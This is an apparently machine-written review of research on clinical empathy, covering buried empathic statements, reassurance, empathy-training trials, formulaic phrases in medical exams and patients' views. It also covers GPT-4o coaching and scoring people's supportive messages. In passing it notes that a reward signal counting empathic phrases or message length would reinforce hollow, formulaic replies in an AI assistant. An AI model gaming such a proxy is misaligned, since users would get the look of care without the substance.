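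### Whether the pause made the difference

The fourfold difference is large, but it doesn't show that pausing caused families to respond. The physicians chose when to pause, and they may have done so when a family already had something to say. A doctor tends to wait when a mother is in tears, and the mother might have kept crying or talking whatever the doctor did.

The family's behaviour can also determine how an empathic statement is coded. Suppose a doctor says "This must be awful" and the father starts describing his fears before the doctor can move on to the ventilator settings. Coders would record an unburied statement and an alliance response. If a quieter father paused for a second and the doctor went on to the ventilator settings, they would record a buried statement. The fathers' readiness to talk would explain the whole difference. A developer who used the length or openness of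 a user's next message as a reward signal would face the same problem, because some people will say more after almost any reply.

Timing may also matter, since both closed questions that October and colleagues quote come from the end of a meeting, when the family may have had nothing left to say. The researchers did not adjust for such differences, and they mention the relative's sex and relationship to the child as possible confounders. Their calculation also treats the 364 statements as independent, although as many as 15 came from a single meeting. A few good listeners who met talkative families could account for many of the alliance responses, so the published confidence interval (10.1 to 32.4) is probably too narrow.

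Researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to stop or carry on after the same sentence to settle the matter. Until someone does, the advice to pause rests on a strong association and on common sense about conversation. People generally respond to the last thing they heard, so a family that has just heard about a ventilator will ask about the ventilator, even if they noticed and valued the sympathy. October and colleagues suggest that families may not hear a buried statement, but their data can't distinguish a family that missed the sympathy from one that had no chance to respond to it.

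### Restating the worry

When a clinician pauses, the patient has a chance to speak, and what the clinician said just before the pause affects how the patient can respond. The best evidence on this comes from conversation analysis, in which researchers transcribe talk in detail, including silences, overlaps and nods, and then judge each remark by how the other speaker responds to it.

Conversation analysts are particularly interested in formulations. In a formulation, one speaker shows an understanding of what the other has just said by rephrasing it (Wu, 2021, *Empathy in nurse-patient interaction*). A doctor might tell the woman waiting for her biopsy result, "So you're afraid yours will turn out like your sister's." Like the checking in Mercer and Reynolds's definition of empathy, this lets her correct the doctor, perhaps by saying that she is really afraid of having to tell their mother.

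Cowell, McGregor and colleagues (2021), in *Physiotherapists' Approaches to Patients' Concerns in Back Pain Consultations*, filmed 19 first appointments with physiotherapists who had taken a course that included communication. One patient, a nurse, looks towards the window as she says that her back will get worse and disable her. The physiotherapist keeps looking at her, nods, and starts a sentence with "so that's why", but the patient talks over her. The patient says that she has seen it happen to other people, that she works twelve-hour shifts, that the job is hard on her back, and that nursing is what she knows how to do. Meanwhile the physiotherapist says little more than "yeah" and "okay".

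The physiotherapist waits until the patient has run out of things to add, then offers a formulation, saying that it's "a bit of a scary outlook for you" at the moment. The patient hadn't used the word "scary". She agrees, then explains that the fear comes from her training, when she met young nurses who were already disabled. She sees herself going the same way.

The physiotherapist had learned that the patient was picturing particular people, which would help her decide what to explain about back pain. "I'm sorry, that sounds really difficult" might not have brought this out. The formulation served as a guess about this patient that the patient could check against what she felt. The physiotherapist also offered it late, after she had heard enough to make a decent guess.

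However, a patient's "yeah" is weaker evidence that the guess was right than what the patient adds to it. Cowell and colleagues note that formulations favour agreement, and most people find it awkward to tell a health professional that they have misunderstood. In another appointment, a physiotherapist asked a man who had learned to expect severe pain for life whether that was frustrating or upsetting. He accepted "frustrating" and added "worrying". A third patient had given up badminton for fear of making his back worse. When the physiotherapist suggested that he was worried about pain limiting his work, he said "definitely" and mentioned that he only got paid when he was there.

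A formulation can be hard to distinguish from a stock phrase. Wu, who analysed 230 minutes of talk between nurses and patients in two Chinese hospitals, describes a patient who intends to change jobs because health matters more than money. The nurse replies, "Health is a priceless wealth." Wu treats this as a formulation, and it does rephrase the patient's point. He laughs and repeats the point in his own words. But the nurse's sentence is close to a proverb and would suit many patients, and he tells her nothing new. The form of a reply is a poor guide to whether it is formulaic, so one has to compare the reply with what the patient said before it and, preferably, afterwards.

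Some of the most productive replies contain no empathic statement. When one of Cowell's patients called her pain very depressing, the clinician responded with a quiet "uhm" and a slow nod. She went on to describe sitting in a chair with painkillers and a blanket to watch her grandsons play football while everyone else stood. A coder counting NURSE statements would not count that response. *Communicating with patients and families about illness progression and end of life*, a review of recorded consultations, also reports that silence or a brief "mm" can be effective after someone raises a sensitive subject. These responses depend on a listener who is visibly present, and a text-based assistant has no obvious equivalent.

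Conversation analysis can show how a reply works but gives little evidence of how often it does. Researchers choose the extracts, and Cowell and colleagues say that their two clinics can't represent ordinary practice. They also note that formulations can close a topic as well as open it. Wu could not link what the nurses said to patient satisfaction. Still, the method supplies detail that teachers of communication need. In *Communicating empathy sympathy and compassion in healthcare consultations*, Ta, Drewery and colleagues criticize current courses for failing to show how clinicians put empathy into practice.

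### When sympathy and medical talk belong together

In *What do displays of empathy do in palliative care consultations?*, Ford, Hepburn and Parry (2019) give reasons to doubt that medical talk always spoils an empathic statement, although October's term "buried" implies that it does. They studied 37 consultations at a British hospice and looked closely at six moments when a doctor built empathy into a medical task.

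In one recorded consultation, a patient with severe breathlessness was offended because a hospital doctor had told her to exercise, which she took to mean that she was exaggerating her illness. The hospice doctor had to give her the same advice. She told the patient to stay as active as she could, immediately added that she knew this was hard, and then gave the reasons. Later the doctor acknowledged that the attacks were frightening and that going to hospital felt important, then pointed out that the last admission hadn't fixed anything, and the patient agreed.

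October's coders would probably have classed both acknowledgments as buried, since the doctor went straight on with medical talk. But the patient had already said how she felt, and the doctor needed to show that her advice took those feelings into account, so the sympathy had to sit next to the advice. The patient's replies were mostly "yeah", so we can't tell from the recording whether the patient became more active. Six chosen extracts also can't overturn a finding based on 364 coded statements, but they suggest that a pause matters most when the clinician still has something to learn about the patient's feelings.

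### Reassurance

A patient who asks "Could this be something serious?" is expressing a fear and also asking for a medical opinion. Ronald Epstein and colleagues at the University of Rochester studied how doctors respond to this question. Medical Xpress' *Patients wonder, 'Could this be something serious?'* (2007) reports that 100 family doctors and internists agreed to two unannounced visits from actors who secretly recorded them. The actors played 48-year-old new patients with chest pain. In some visits the pain was typical of acid reflux, and in others it was vague and hard to explain. The actors had prompts to deliver, such as saying that they had been hearing a lot about cancer and heart disease.

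They delivered 613 of these prompts, about three per visit. *Physicians should empathize with patients who are worried*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports that doctors acknowledged the concern in 40% of their responses, asked further clinical questions in 17%, explained without reassuring in 11%, reassured in 10% and empathized in 6%. When doctors empathized, they usually did so early, and this tended to lead to more questions about the patient's condition. When the doctor moved on to an examination or a prescription, the subject tended to change.

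Epstein's team also found that doctors who expressed empathy to an actor tended to get higher ratings from their real patients for trust and other personal aspects of care. The ratings came from 4,746 questionnaires completed in waiting rooms, so they don't record anyone's reaction to a particular sentence. The association was statistically significant only for the visits with unexplained pain.

Medical Xpress reports that reassurance sometimes increased patients' anxiety. The recorded patients were actors told to sound worried, so this is weak evidence by itself, but an experiment with real patients points the same way. In *Why Reassurance Fails in Patients with Unexplained Symptoms*, Rief, Heitmüller and colleagues (2006) played a recorded medical report to 33 people with unexplained symptoms, 22 with major depression and 30 healthy volunteers. The doctor on the tape rejected most of the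 possible medical causes. When recalling the report, the people with unexplained symptoms still gave higher estimates than the other listeners of how likely the doctor thought a medical cause was. A patient told "it's almost certainly not your heart" may therefore remember a heart problem as more likely than the doctor meant.

Patients seem to want reasons why they needn't worry. In *Doctor, please tell me it's nothing serious*, an interview study, patients who feared a serious disease felt reassured when their doctor explained why the complaint wasn't serious and what harmless thing was causing it. In *New Research Investigates How Physicians Can Best Reassure Patients*, Brewer (2026) describes a similar finding by Caroline Tietbohl and colleagues, who studied videos of 30 visits. Reassurance worked when the physician asked about the concern, went through the evidence and then said plainly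 that there was no problem. If a step was missing, patients kept pursuing the concern. Tietbohl says that appealing to patients' emotions did not reassure them.

Tietbohl's and Epstein's studies mostly concern different situations, though their results seem contradictory. Tietbohl's physicians had good news and could back it up. Epstein found the link with empathy where the pain was unexplained and the doctor had fewer facts to offer. Sympathy is more valuable when the clinician has no answer to give, but it is a poor substitute for an available one.

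A correct answer can leave part of a patient's worry unaddressed. In the hospice study, a doctor was explaining that getting out of breath isn't harmful in itself when the patient cut in to say she knew that, but it was frightening at the time. The doctor agreed that it was frightening and said they needed to help her manage it.

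## Trials of empathy training

In the recordings, clinicians chose their own replies, so it is hard to tell what the replies caused. Training trials avoid part of this problem because researchers randomly choose which clinicians to teach to respond to emotion, then compare them with untrained clinicians. The size of the effect depends heavily on what the researchers measure. Training makes clinicians more confident, and they usually say more empathic things in recordings. Their patients notice little difference, and there is hardly any sign of an effect on patients' health.

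One British trial, Talking in Primary Care, shows most of this decline. Bishop, Becque and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of communication skills e-learning for primary care practitioners*, randomly divided 53 general practices in England and Wales into two groups. In 25 practices, 115 doctors, nurses, physiotherapists and other staff got access to EMPathicO, an online course on showing empathy and realistic optimism. The 118 practitioners in the other 28 practices carried on as usual. EMPathicO has three short modules, after which practitioners set goals for their own consultations. Its designers meant it to take less than an hour, but practitioners spent an average of 81 minutes on it.

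The 1,682 patients who filled in questionnaires did not know that anyone had taken a course, and practitioners did not know which patients were taking part. The table shows practitioners' self-ratings, then the results for the 806 patients who came about muscle or joint pain. The last column shows each difference divided by the approximate standard deviation of the scores, so that different scales can be compared.

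| Outcome | Difference, trained minus untrained | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners' confidence in showing empathy, 8 weeks (0–10) | +0.78 | 0.58 |
| The same, 34 weeks | +0.63 | 0.51 |
| Patients' rating of the practitioner's empathy (10–50) | −0.49 | −0.05 |
| Patients' satisfaction with the consultation (1–7) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| How able patients felt to cope, over 6 months (1–7) | +0.17 | 0.13 |
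| Pain, over 6 months (0–10, higher is worse) | +0.06 | 0.03 |

Only the two differences in confidence are statistically significant. In November 2025, the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Talking in Primary Care* (2022), listed only a preprint, so the results had apparently not yet appeared in a journal.

### Clinicians' confidence

Clinicians tend to like this kind of training and believe it works. *Mixed methods evaluation of using the ‘EMPathicO’ communication skills e-learning* (Teasdale, Dewar-Haggart and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 practitioners who took the course, held before anyone knew the trial's results. They generally said they had put their goals into practice without lengthening their consultations, and that patients had benefited. Tulsky, whose own trial is described below, told *Scientific American* reporter Harmon that nearly all the doctors said they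 were changing how they practised.

Some evaluations rely only on clinicians' own accounts of the training. *Serious illness communication skills training for emergency physicians and advanced practice providers* describes a four-hour course that 879 clinicians in 33 emergency departments completed. The researchers judged its effectiveness from 326 reflections that clinicians wrote in an optional survey.

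An experiment outside medicine suggests that such reports are very weak evidence of behaviour. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 American adults to offer written support to someone in trouble. GPT-4o, a language model, played that person, who had lost a job, for example, or whose parent had just died. Each participant had three conversations of about four minutes and rated their own performance after each one.

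GPT-4o also scored the conversations. Participants got credit for encouraging the other person to say more, validating their feelings and showing understanding, and lost points for giving unrequested advice, talking about themselves and dismissing feelings. After 87% of conversations, participants said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but GPT-4o scored them as doing so effectively in 9%. For encouraging the other person to talk, the figures were 74% and 18%.

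The two sets of scores were almost unrelated, so participants who thought they had shown a lot of understanding did no better than those who thought they had shown little. This is more telling than the gaps between the scores, which a harsh judge could produce. Questionnaires about participants' general empathy did not predict their scores either. Kumar and colleagues conclude that people often feel empathy but fail to express it. Their participants were not clinicians, but there is no obvious reason why a doctor would be a much better judge of whether sympathy had come across.

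This matters for the British trial because nobody observed the consultations. Bishop and colleagues had dropped a requirement for practitioners to film themselves after it put people off in an earlier study, and only three chose to do it. They discuss whether practitioners failed to adopt the techniques, and respond that practitioners described using them. The consultations may still have barely changed.

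### Observed behaviour

*Enhancing communication between oncologists and patients with a computer-based training program* (Tulsky, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial involving 48 oncologists and 264 patients with advanced cancer in North Carolina and Pittsburgh. According to Duke Health's *Doctors Can Learn Empathy Through a Computer-Based Tutorial*, the researchers first recorded four to eight visits with each doctor. All the doctors then attended a one-hour lecture on communication, and a random half also received a tutorial on CD-ROM.

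The tutorial taught doctors to recognise when a patient expressed a negative emotion and respond to it. It also played them extracts from their own recorded visits, with comments on what they could have done better. The doctors committed to specific changes and got a reminder before their next recorded clinic. *Use of and reactions to a tailored CD-ROM* (2009) reports that 21 of the 24 doctors used the disc, for a median of 64 minutes.

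In the recordings made afterwards, doctors who had received the tutorial made 1.9 times as many empathic statements as those who had only heard the lecture (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3). Their odds of answering a negative emotion with empathy were 2.1 times as high (1.1 to 4.2). The press release reports this as "twice as often", which overstates the effect because, like the figure of 18 in October's study, 2.1 is a ratio of odds, not of frequencies. If untrained doctors answered 27% of emotions with empathy, as they did in the earlier phase of Tulsky's project, an odds ratio of 2.1 would take trained doctors to about 44%, or 1.6 times as often. That is still a good result for an hour's work. Doctors who had only attended the lecture did not improve, so being told about empathy seems to have achieved little by itself.

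Other trials have also found that training changes behaviour. In *Enduring impact of communication skills training* (2003), Fallowfield, Jenkins and colleagues filmed 160 British oncologists with real patients. Those who took a course asked fewer leading questions and responded more to patients' cues, and these changes were still present a year later. A Cochrane review of communication training in cancer care found that trained staff showed more empathy.

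Many of the larger improvements come from tests with actors. In *Training to Promote Empathic Communication in Graduate Medical Education*, junior doctors offered a workshop and bedside feedback showed 33% more of the behaviours on a checklist when they met an actor playing a patient. Fewer than half of those who completed the workshop also received the bedside feedback. An actor's visit resembles the workshop exercises, and the junior doctor knows that someone is marking it, whereas on a ward the doctor has to notice unprompted when a patient needs empathy, with other patients waiting.

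### Coaching by a language model

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether participants could learn to express more of the empathy they said they felt. Between conversations, some participants watched two videos by a communication expert, each under a minute long. Others got written feedback from GPT-4o on the conversation they had just finished and could ask it questions. A third group got both, and a control group got neither.

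Compared with the control group, the overall score rose by 0.55 standard deviations with the videos, 0.98 with the feedback and 1.26 with both. Participants who got feedback gave less unrequested advice and asked more about the other person's experience. However, many participants changed little. The share who improved by more than measurement error could explain was 3% in the control group, 9% with videos, 22% with feedback and 26% with both.

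GPT-4o played the person in trouble, then coached and scored participants using the same list of behaviours. Participants could therefore have learned what GPT-4o scores highly, much as a medical student learns an examiner's checklist. To check this, Kumar and colleagues showed 150 other people pairs of conversations and asked which one would make someone feel more heard. When GPT-4o's scores differed by one point, people chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They chose it 73% of the time when the scores differed by five points, and 93% when they differed by ten.

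The feedback raised scores by about three points. Kumar and colleagues say that an observer would therefore prefer the coached conversation about two-thirds of the time, but the curve they fitted to the choices gives about 58%. So observers can notice the improvement, but it is quite easy to miss. The experiment can't show whether the skill lasts, because all three conversations happened in a single session, or whether it comforts anyone, because no one in actual trouble took part.

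Coaching of this kind might make everyone sound alike. The researchers compared each message with the most similar message another participant wrote in the same situation, and gave it a novelty score of 1 minus the similarity. Typical human conversations scored between 0.40 and 0.44. When four language models played the supporter instead, they averaged between 0.18 and 0.20.

Participants who had only the AI feedback showed no significant loss of novelty. For those who had both feedback and videos, novelty fell by 0.024 by the third conversation, a small fraction of the gap between participants and the language models. Participants picked up short phrases from the coach, such as "it sounds like", in about a quarter of coached conversations, but very rarely copied a whole recommended sentence.

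However, the highest-scoring tenth of human conversations was less varied than the rest, with novelty of 0.35 to 0.38. Perhaps good support takes fewer forms than bad support, or perhaps GPT-4o favours a particular style. Either way, people who practised for months might converge more than these participants, who practised for twenty minutes.

### What patients notice

In Tulsky and colleagues' trial, patients trusted trained oncologists 0.1 of a point more than untrained ones, but the confidence interval ran from 0.0 to 0.2, so the true difference could be close to zero. Healio's *Computer program improved communication between oncologists, patients* (2012) quotes the researchers as saying that no earlier communication training for physicians had been shown to improve patients' trust. The tutorial was meant to improve the doctors' communication skills, but patients' ratings of those skills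 did not differ significantly between the two groups.

A much longer course did no better. Randall Curtis of the University of Washington led a trial with 391 trainees in internal medicine and 81 trainee nurse practitioners. Half, chosen at random, took eight sessions on talking to seriously ill patients, in which they practised with actors playing patients and relatives. Each session lasted four hours, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The others had their usual education.

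*Interprofessional communication skills training for serious illness* (Bays, Engelberg and colleagues, 2014) compared recordings of trainees talking with actors before and after the same programme, and found improvement in eight of the 11 behaviours coded. But real patients gave trained clinicians 6.5 out of 10 for communication and untrained ones 6.3. After statistical adjustment the difference was 0.4 points, with a confidence interval from −0.1 to 0.9. Families' ratings differed by only 0.1. A large benefit would probably have shown up in 1,866 ratings from patients and 936 from relatives, though fewer than half of the patients responded.

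In *Medical Residents and Nurse Practitioners*, an interview about the trial, Curtis points out that patients who described their health as poor rated trained clinicians more highly. That makes sense, because the course was about serious illness and these patients had the most reason to need it. But the trial found no overall effect, and subgroup results from such trials often aren't replicated.

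In the Talking in Primary Care trial, patients rated trained practitioners an average of 39.2 out of 50 for empathy and untrained ones 39.6. The confidence interval rules out a benefit of more than about 0.17 standard deviations. The course also taught optimism, and patients saw no difference in that either.

Some studies have had better results. In a 2012 trial led by Helen Riess, a psychiatrist in Boston, patients gave higher empathy ratings to junior doctors who had taken her course. Bishop and colleagues cite a 2024 review of randomised trials as evidence that empathy training makes patients more satisfied. So patients can notice the effects of training, but they may still see little difference in a clinician who has become more confident or who scores better with an actor.

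### Health

Observational studies link doctors' empathy to better patient health. O'Reilly (2011), in *Can a computer program teach patient empathy?*, cites diabetes research in which 56% of patients with highly empathic doctors had well-controlled blood sugar, compared with 40% of patients whose doctors were low in empathy. But highly empathic doctors may differ in other ways. For example, they might be more thorough, or their patients might find it easier to follow advice.

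Before the EMPathicO trial, *Harnessing Placebo Effects in Primary Care*, a paper by the training's developers, said that training can change how practitioners communicate, but that there was too little evidence that it affects patients' health. The trial has not supplied that evidence. Over six months, pain was almost identical in the two groups, and so was enablement, meaning how able patients felt to understand and cope with their condition. For patients who came about something other than pain, enablement was slightly lower in the trained group, but this difference was also not statistically significant.

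Bishop and colleagues still estimate a 97% probability that the course is cost-effective for patients with pain. The course cost 42 pence per patient, and health-care costs and quality of life both slightly favoured it, though neither difference was statistically significant. Because the course is so cheap, even slight differences in its favour are enough to make it a sensible choice for a health service. That is a much weaker claim than saying it makes patients better.

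Only Curtis's trial showed a clear change in health, and it was for the worse. Patients of trained clinicians scored 2.2 points higher on a 24-point scale of depressive symptoms, after adjustment. The increase was largest for patients of first-year doctors. Curtis says the increase is smaller than the change usually considered important to patients, and that conversations about the end of life may have made some people sad. If he is right, the training changed what clinicians and patients talked about, and it affected patients in a way their ratings of communication did not reflect. Inexperienced doctors may have learned to raise the subject of dying before they learned to help patients with what came next.

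### Why so little reaches patients

An experiment with videos is evidence that empathic behaviour matters to patients. In *Communicating the diagnosis of cancer or depression*, patients with one of those conditions watched a practitioner give a diagnosis either empathically or unempathically. Those who saw the empathic version rated the practitioner as more empathic, by a little over half a standard deviation, and as a more skilled communicator. Each patient saw only one version, so they noticed the empathy without a comparison.

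The same experiment suggests why training trials so often find no effect. Its scripts were designed to differ throughout, yet perceived empathy differed only moderately. A course moves a clinician only part of the way from one style to the other. If it moved them a quarter of the way, patients' ratings might rise by about 0.14 standard deviations, an increase that even Talking in Primary Care was too small to rule out. This reasoning doesn't extend to health outcomes, because a video can show that patients perceive empathy but not that it eases their pain.

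A second explanation is that training adds phrases that coders can count but changes little else in the visit. The numbers in Tulsky's project make this plausible. Tulsky reports that in the project's earlier phase, patients expressed no negative emotion in 62% of visits. At 0.7 expressions per visit, raising the share that doctors answered from 27% to 44% would add one empathic response per doctor about every eight visits. Most patients would have had the same visit with an untrained doctor, which makes it surprising that trust changed at all. O'Reilly's report that even trained doctors responded to emotions less than once every other visit also fits this explanation.

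Researchers have sometimes measured outcomes that clinicians could improve just by changing their vocabulary. Razavi, Delvaux and colleagues (2002), in *Does training increase the use of more emotionally laden words by nurses*, analysed the emotional words that 115 cancer nurses used in interviews before and after a workshop. A nurse can use more of these words without listening any better. Similarly, a trained doctor can make more empathic statements but bury them in other talk, particularly if the phrases feel awkward to say. A coder who counts empathic statements would still credit that doctor, and a reward signal based on the same count would reinforce the same behaviour in an AI assistant.

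There is some evidence on each side of this explanation. In *Effect of individualized communication skills training on physicians' discussion of clinical trials*, raters scored 40 physicians without knowing which had taken a course. The course improved scores on items specific to its subject, but the improvement in general communication skills was not statistically significant, which suggests that the physicians learned the checklist. However, the raters' overall impression of the trained physicians also improved. Duke Health reports that Tulsky's trained oncologists became better at drawing out patients' concerns, which takes more than a stock sentence.

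The amount of training may not explain why the trials' results differed. Curtis's trainees could attend 32 hours of sessions, but patients' ratings did not improve significantly. Tulsky's oncologists spent about an hour on a training disc, and patients' trust rose slightly. Medical Xpress' *Simulation-based communication training does not improve quality of end-of-life care* (2013) suggests that in Curtis's trial, either the gain in skill was too small for patients to notice or trainees did not remember the training when they needed it. More hours might help with the first problem, but the second would require reminders in the clinic, which Tulsky's doctors had.

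Feedback on learners' own conversations may matter more than hours of training. Tulsky's tutorial provided such feedback, as did GPT-4o in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, where it helped more than general advice delivered by video. EMPathicO used material from an earlier course, KEPe-WARM, whose participants filmed their consultations and reflected on them. Bishop and colleagues say that KEPe-WARM significantly affected patients' satisfaction, and they suggest that leaving out the filming may have weakened EMPathicO. This pattern is promising but not conclusive, because the courses differed in many other ways. A trial could test the effect of feedback directly by giving everyone the same lessons but only half of them feedback on their real consultations.

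Patients' questionnaires may also be too insensitive to detect improvements. Curtis argues that patients and families don't know what to expect from clinicians and might need prompting to recognise better communication. Patients may also be rating more than the conversation. Bishop and colleagues suggest that a pleasant ten minutes with a doctor may have little effect on ratings after a long struggle to get the appointment. But the patients who watched the videos told the two styles apart without prompting, so any insensitivity in the questionnaires probably hides only small improvements.

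The clinicians who volunteer for these trials may have had less to learn than their colleagues, because doctors who routinely ignore their patients' fears are unlikely to sign up for a two-day course on responding to them. On average, 38% of eligible practitioners in each practice joined Talking in Primary Care. *Oncology Communication Skills Training* describes a Japanese trial in which only 30 of the 153 oncologists at two hospitals agreed to take part.

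## Interviews and surveys: how formulaic empathy is perceived

Teachers of communication warn that patients can tell when a clinician's sympathy is hollow, but few researchers have asked patients about it. Most of the evidence comes from trainees, who have to say the stock phrases, and from simulated patients, who are trained by medical schools to act as patients. *‘I’m sorry to hear that’* (Laughey, Brown and Finn, 2020) acknowledges that there is very little research on the effect of hollow statements. It cites interviews with simulated patients, conducted by Laughey's own team, for the claim that insincerity is easy to detect. Trainees, simulated patients and real patients encounter these phrases in different circumstances, so a complaint from one group is weak evidence about the others.

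### Trainees

Laughey and colleagues interviewed 19 students at two English medical schools who were training as physician associates, clinicians who qualify through an intensive two-year course that includes placements shared with medical students. The students felt pressure to say "I'm sorry to hear that", or something similar, whether or not they were sorry. Students described the phrase as a way to tick a box. A supervising doctor had corrected one student several times for leaving out such words, which the student thought would sound robotic. Another got negative feedback after a practice OSCE for showing no empathy to someone the student wouldn't have sympathised with anyway.

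Laughey and colleagues called the resulting discomfort "empathic dissonance". A student feels obliged to voice empathy, knows that it isn't sincere and worries that the patient will notice. The students also saw qualified doctors use sympathy to avoid a conversation. One said that doctors in general practice who were short of time would say how sorry they felt and go straight to the next question. The coders in October's study would have called this buried empathy.

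Interviews like these can't show how common the discomfort is. One of the prepared questions asked students to comment on the teaching of empathic statements, and the two interviewers, both doctors, acknowledged that they thought of empathy as emotional resonance. Either the question or the interviewers' view could have encouraged students to complain about saying things they didn't feel.

Students elsewhere have made the same complaints, however. In *Being kind in unkind spaces*, Harvey and Stacey (2024) interviewed 23 first-year students at an American medical school. Seventeen criticised the empathic statements they had to use, calling them "forced" or "formulaic", and eight described empathic dissonance. One said that the school required three examples of empathy in every practice interview. Another told a friend he was "really sorry" that a delivery app didn't have the breakfast sandwich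 the friend wanted, then wondered why he had used his "doctor voice". A third had spent so much time practising faking emotions that he had come to think they mattered less in medicine.

Laughey, Atkinson and colleagues heard much the same from 13 senior students and nine tutors in England (*Empathy in Medical Education*, 2021). One student described saying "oh that must be really hard?" in an exam to get the mark. In *Learning Language, Un/Learning Empathy in Medical School*, a medical student recalls a lecture that taught empathy as an acronym. Classmates joked about memorising letters to be more caring, and most expected the acronym to earn them a few points in their clinical exam.

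Some of this discomfort probably comes from the acting. Seven of Harvey and Stacey's students said empathy was harder because they knew the patient was pretending. One lost patience with an actor who moaned and rubbed his temples, but said he would have been horrified if the pain had been real. A pharmacy student in *Exploring Pharmacy Students’ Perceptions of Feedback and Self-Reflection in Patient Counselling Simulations* also found it hard to be sincere with a tutor playing the patient.

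Brodahl, Storøy and colleagues (2022), in *Medical students’ experiences when empathizing with patients’ emotional issues*, avoided this problem by letting 11 Norwegian students believe that the patient, an actor playing a woman with an inherited kidney disease, was real. Immediately afterwards, the students watched clips of the moments when she had expressed worry or anger and explained what they had been thinking. Many still described their replies as technique. One student recalled silently asking her communication teacher what to say next. She also feared sounding "made up", because a doctor who calls something sad and then changes the subject seems to contradict herself.

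One of these students guessed that patients quickly recognise "fake empathy", while another guessed that patients have no way of knowing whether a doctor is being honest.

### How a checklist empties a phrase

An examiner in an OSCE can hear whether a candidate uses a sympathetic phrase, but not whether they are paying attention. Harada, Hirayama and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the empathy of medical students during medical interview training in Japan*, say that assessors judge empathy chiefly by whether the candidate used empathetic phrases. A candidate who leaves the phrase out may therefore lose a mark, while one who says it unnecessarily usually loses nothing, so the safest policy is to say it to everyone.

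Once everyone says it, the phrase tells a patient less. Suppose that half of all doctors are listening carefully, and that 80% of those who are listening say "that must be hard", compared with 20% of those who aren't. For a patient who hears the phrase, the probability that the doctor is listening is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 80\%$$

If an examination leads 95% of both attentive and inattentive doctors to use an empathic phrase, the probability that a doctor who uses it is attentive falls to 50%, which is what the patient would have guessed before the doctor spoke. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever a checklist makes inattentive people sound like attentive ones. The phrase might still comfort the patient, but it is no longer evidence that the doctor has paid attention.

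One of the teachers Harvey and Stacey interviewed described formulaic empathy in a regular exercise at her school, where a simulated patient wants to stop smoking and can't. Students say "That must make you frustrated" and then keep repeating the word "frustrated". Most of them would pass a checklist item on acknowledging emotion, but they miss the reasons the patient smokes, which include trouble at work and a teenage daughter who is "going off the rails".

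In *Assessing institutional empathy in medical settings*, Atkins and Roberts (2018) also regard empathy as particularly hard to measure in role-play examinations. In their physician associate study, Laughey and colleagues question whether OSCEs should assess empathy at all. They suggest that if OSCEs do, only a few stations should assess it, such as those on breaking bad news. Candidates would then have no reason to express sympathy for every minor injury, but they could still recite the stock phrase at the remaining stations. To make the phrase informative again, examiners would also have to deduct marks when it didn't suit the patient.

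### Surface acting and deep acting

Many of the students assumed that empathy is genuine only if it comes naturally. Eric Larson and Xin Yao took a different view in *Clinical empathy as emotional labor in the patient-physician relationship*. They argued that doctors do emotional labour, which means managing the feelings they have and show as part of their job. Researchers had already studied this in flight attendants and bill collectors.

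They distinguish deep acting from surface acting. In deep acting, the doctor works up a suitable reaction before and during the meeting, as a method actor would. For example, before seeing the woman with the biopsy, a doctor might remember waiting for news about a relative. In surface acting, the doctor shows the expression and says the words without the thoughts or feelings that normally go with them.

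The University of Washington's *Acting techniques may help doctors empathize with their patients* (2005) reports Larson and Yao's argument that health professionals should show empathy even when it is hard, because it is essential to healing relationships. A patient seen at the end of a long shift needs it as much as the first patient of the day. According to Harvey and Stacey, Larson and Yao also argue that acting empathically eventually leads to genuine empathy.

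According to Brodahl and colleagues, Larson and Yao see no ethical problem with performing understanding because people hide their true feelings all the time. Brodahl and colleagues disagree, arguing that students who learn to do this, whatever they actually think, face a real moral dilemma. They also fear that such students will lose a source of clinical judgement, since doctors' own reactions and interpretations help them understand patients.

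This objection is much stronger against surface acting than against deep acting, which requires the doctor to think about the patient. Laughey and colleagues blur the difference when they liken cognitive empathy to surface acting. By Larson and Yao's definition, a surface actor lacks the matching thoughts as well as the feelings. A doctor who calmly works out that the sister's cancer is what makes Thursday frightening understands something a surface actor doesn't, and so can say something more useful. We don't know whether a language model can do anything like deep acting, but readers can check whether its reply takes account of what the user disclosed.

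### Simulated patients

In *Medical communication*, by Laughey, Grandal and Finn, 18 simulated patients from two English medical schools described what makes a student good or bad at talking to patients. They generally welcomed empathic statements, including simple ones such as "that must be really difficult for you". They also liked students to mention what they noticed, for example that the patient looked anxious.

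They said insincere statements were easy to spot. One found it "very clear" when a student had simply remembered that it was time to make an empathic statement. Another recalled a student whose statements didn't seem genuine because her face showed no emotion. Laughey and colleagues concluded that teachers should warn students against forcing empathic statements, and that the words need the support of eye contact and a suitable facial expression.

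Simulated patients are unusually well placed to notice formulaic empathy because they play the same scene with one student after another and often know what the school teaches. Fourteen of the 18 were also trained or working actors. A real patient who hears "that must be really difficult" once, from one doctor, has much less to compare it with.

The researchers also had no record of what the students had felt, and no one tested whether the simulated patients were right. A simulated patient who is fooled by a good performance will remember it as sincere, so people can be very confident that they spot fake empathy while missing much of it.

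Harada and colleagues' results are more favourable to the phrases. After practice interviews with fifth-year students in Tokyo, 36 simulated patients rated the students on several points, such as eye contact and whether they had given the patient enough time to talk. Several of these ratings correlated with the patients' feeling that the student had been empathic throughout. When Harada and colleagues analysed the ratings together, only the student's use of phrases that expressed empathy independently predicted that feeling.

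That finding is weaker than it sounds, because each simulated patient supplied both ratings, and "used phrases that expressed empathy" means nearly the same thing as "was empathic". With 36 questionnaires, the analysis also had little power to detect a separate effect of eye contact or time. Some simulated patients felt empathy from students who had used no such phrases. Still, the result fits the English interviews quite well, since the simulated patients there also liked the phrases when students didn't seem to be saying them for the examiner.

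### Patients

Real patients have said more about what they want from doctors in general than about particular sentences doctors use. Mercer, Cawston and Bikker (2007), in *Quality in general practice consultations*, report on 11 focus groups with 72 people in a deprived part of Glasgow. Participants wanted a doctor who listened, treated them as individuals, explained things clearly and understood the "bigger picture" of their lives. One person on methadone wanted the doctor to see "me, the person, not a bottle of methadone". Advice about healthy living often irritated people because it ignored the local shops, low incomes and family pressures.

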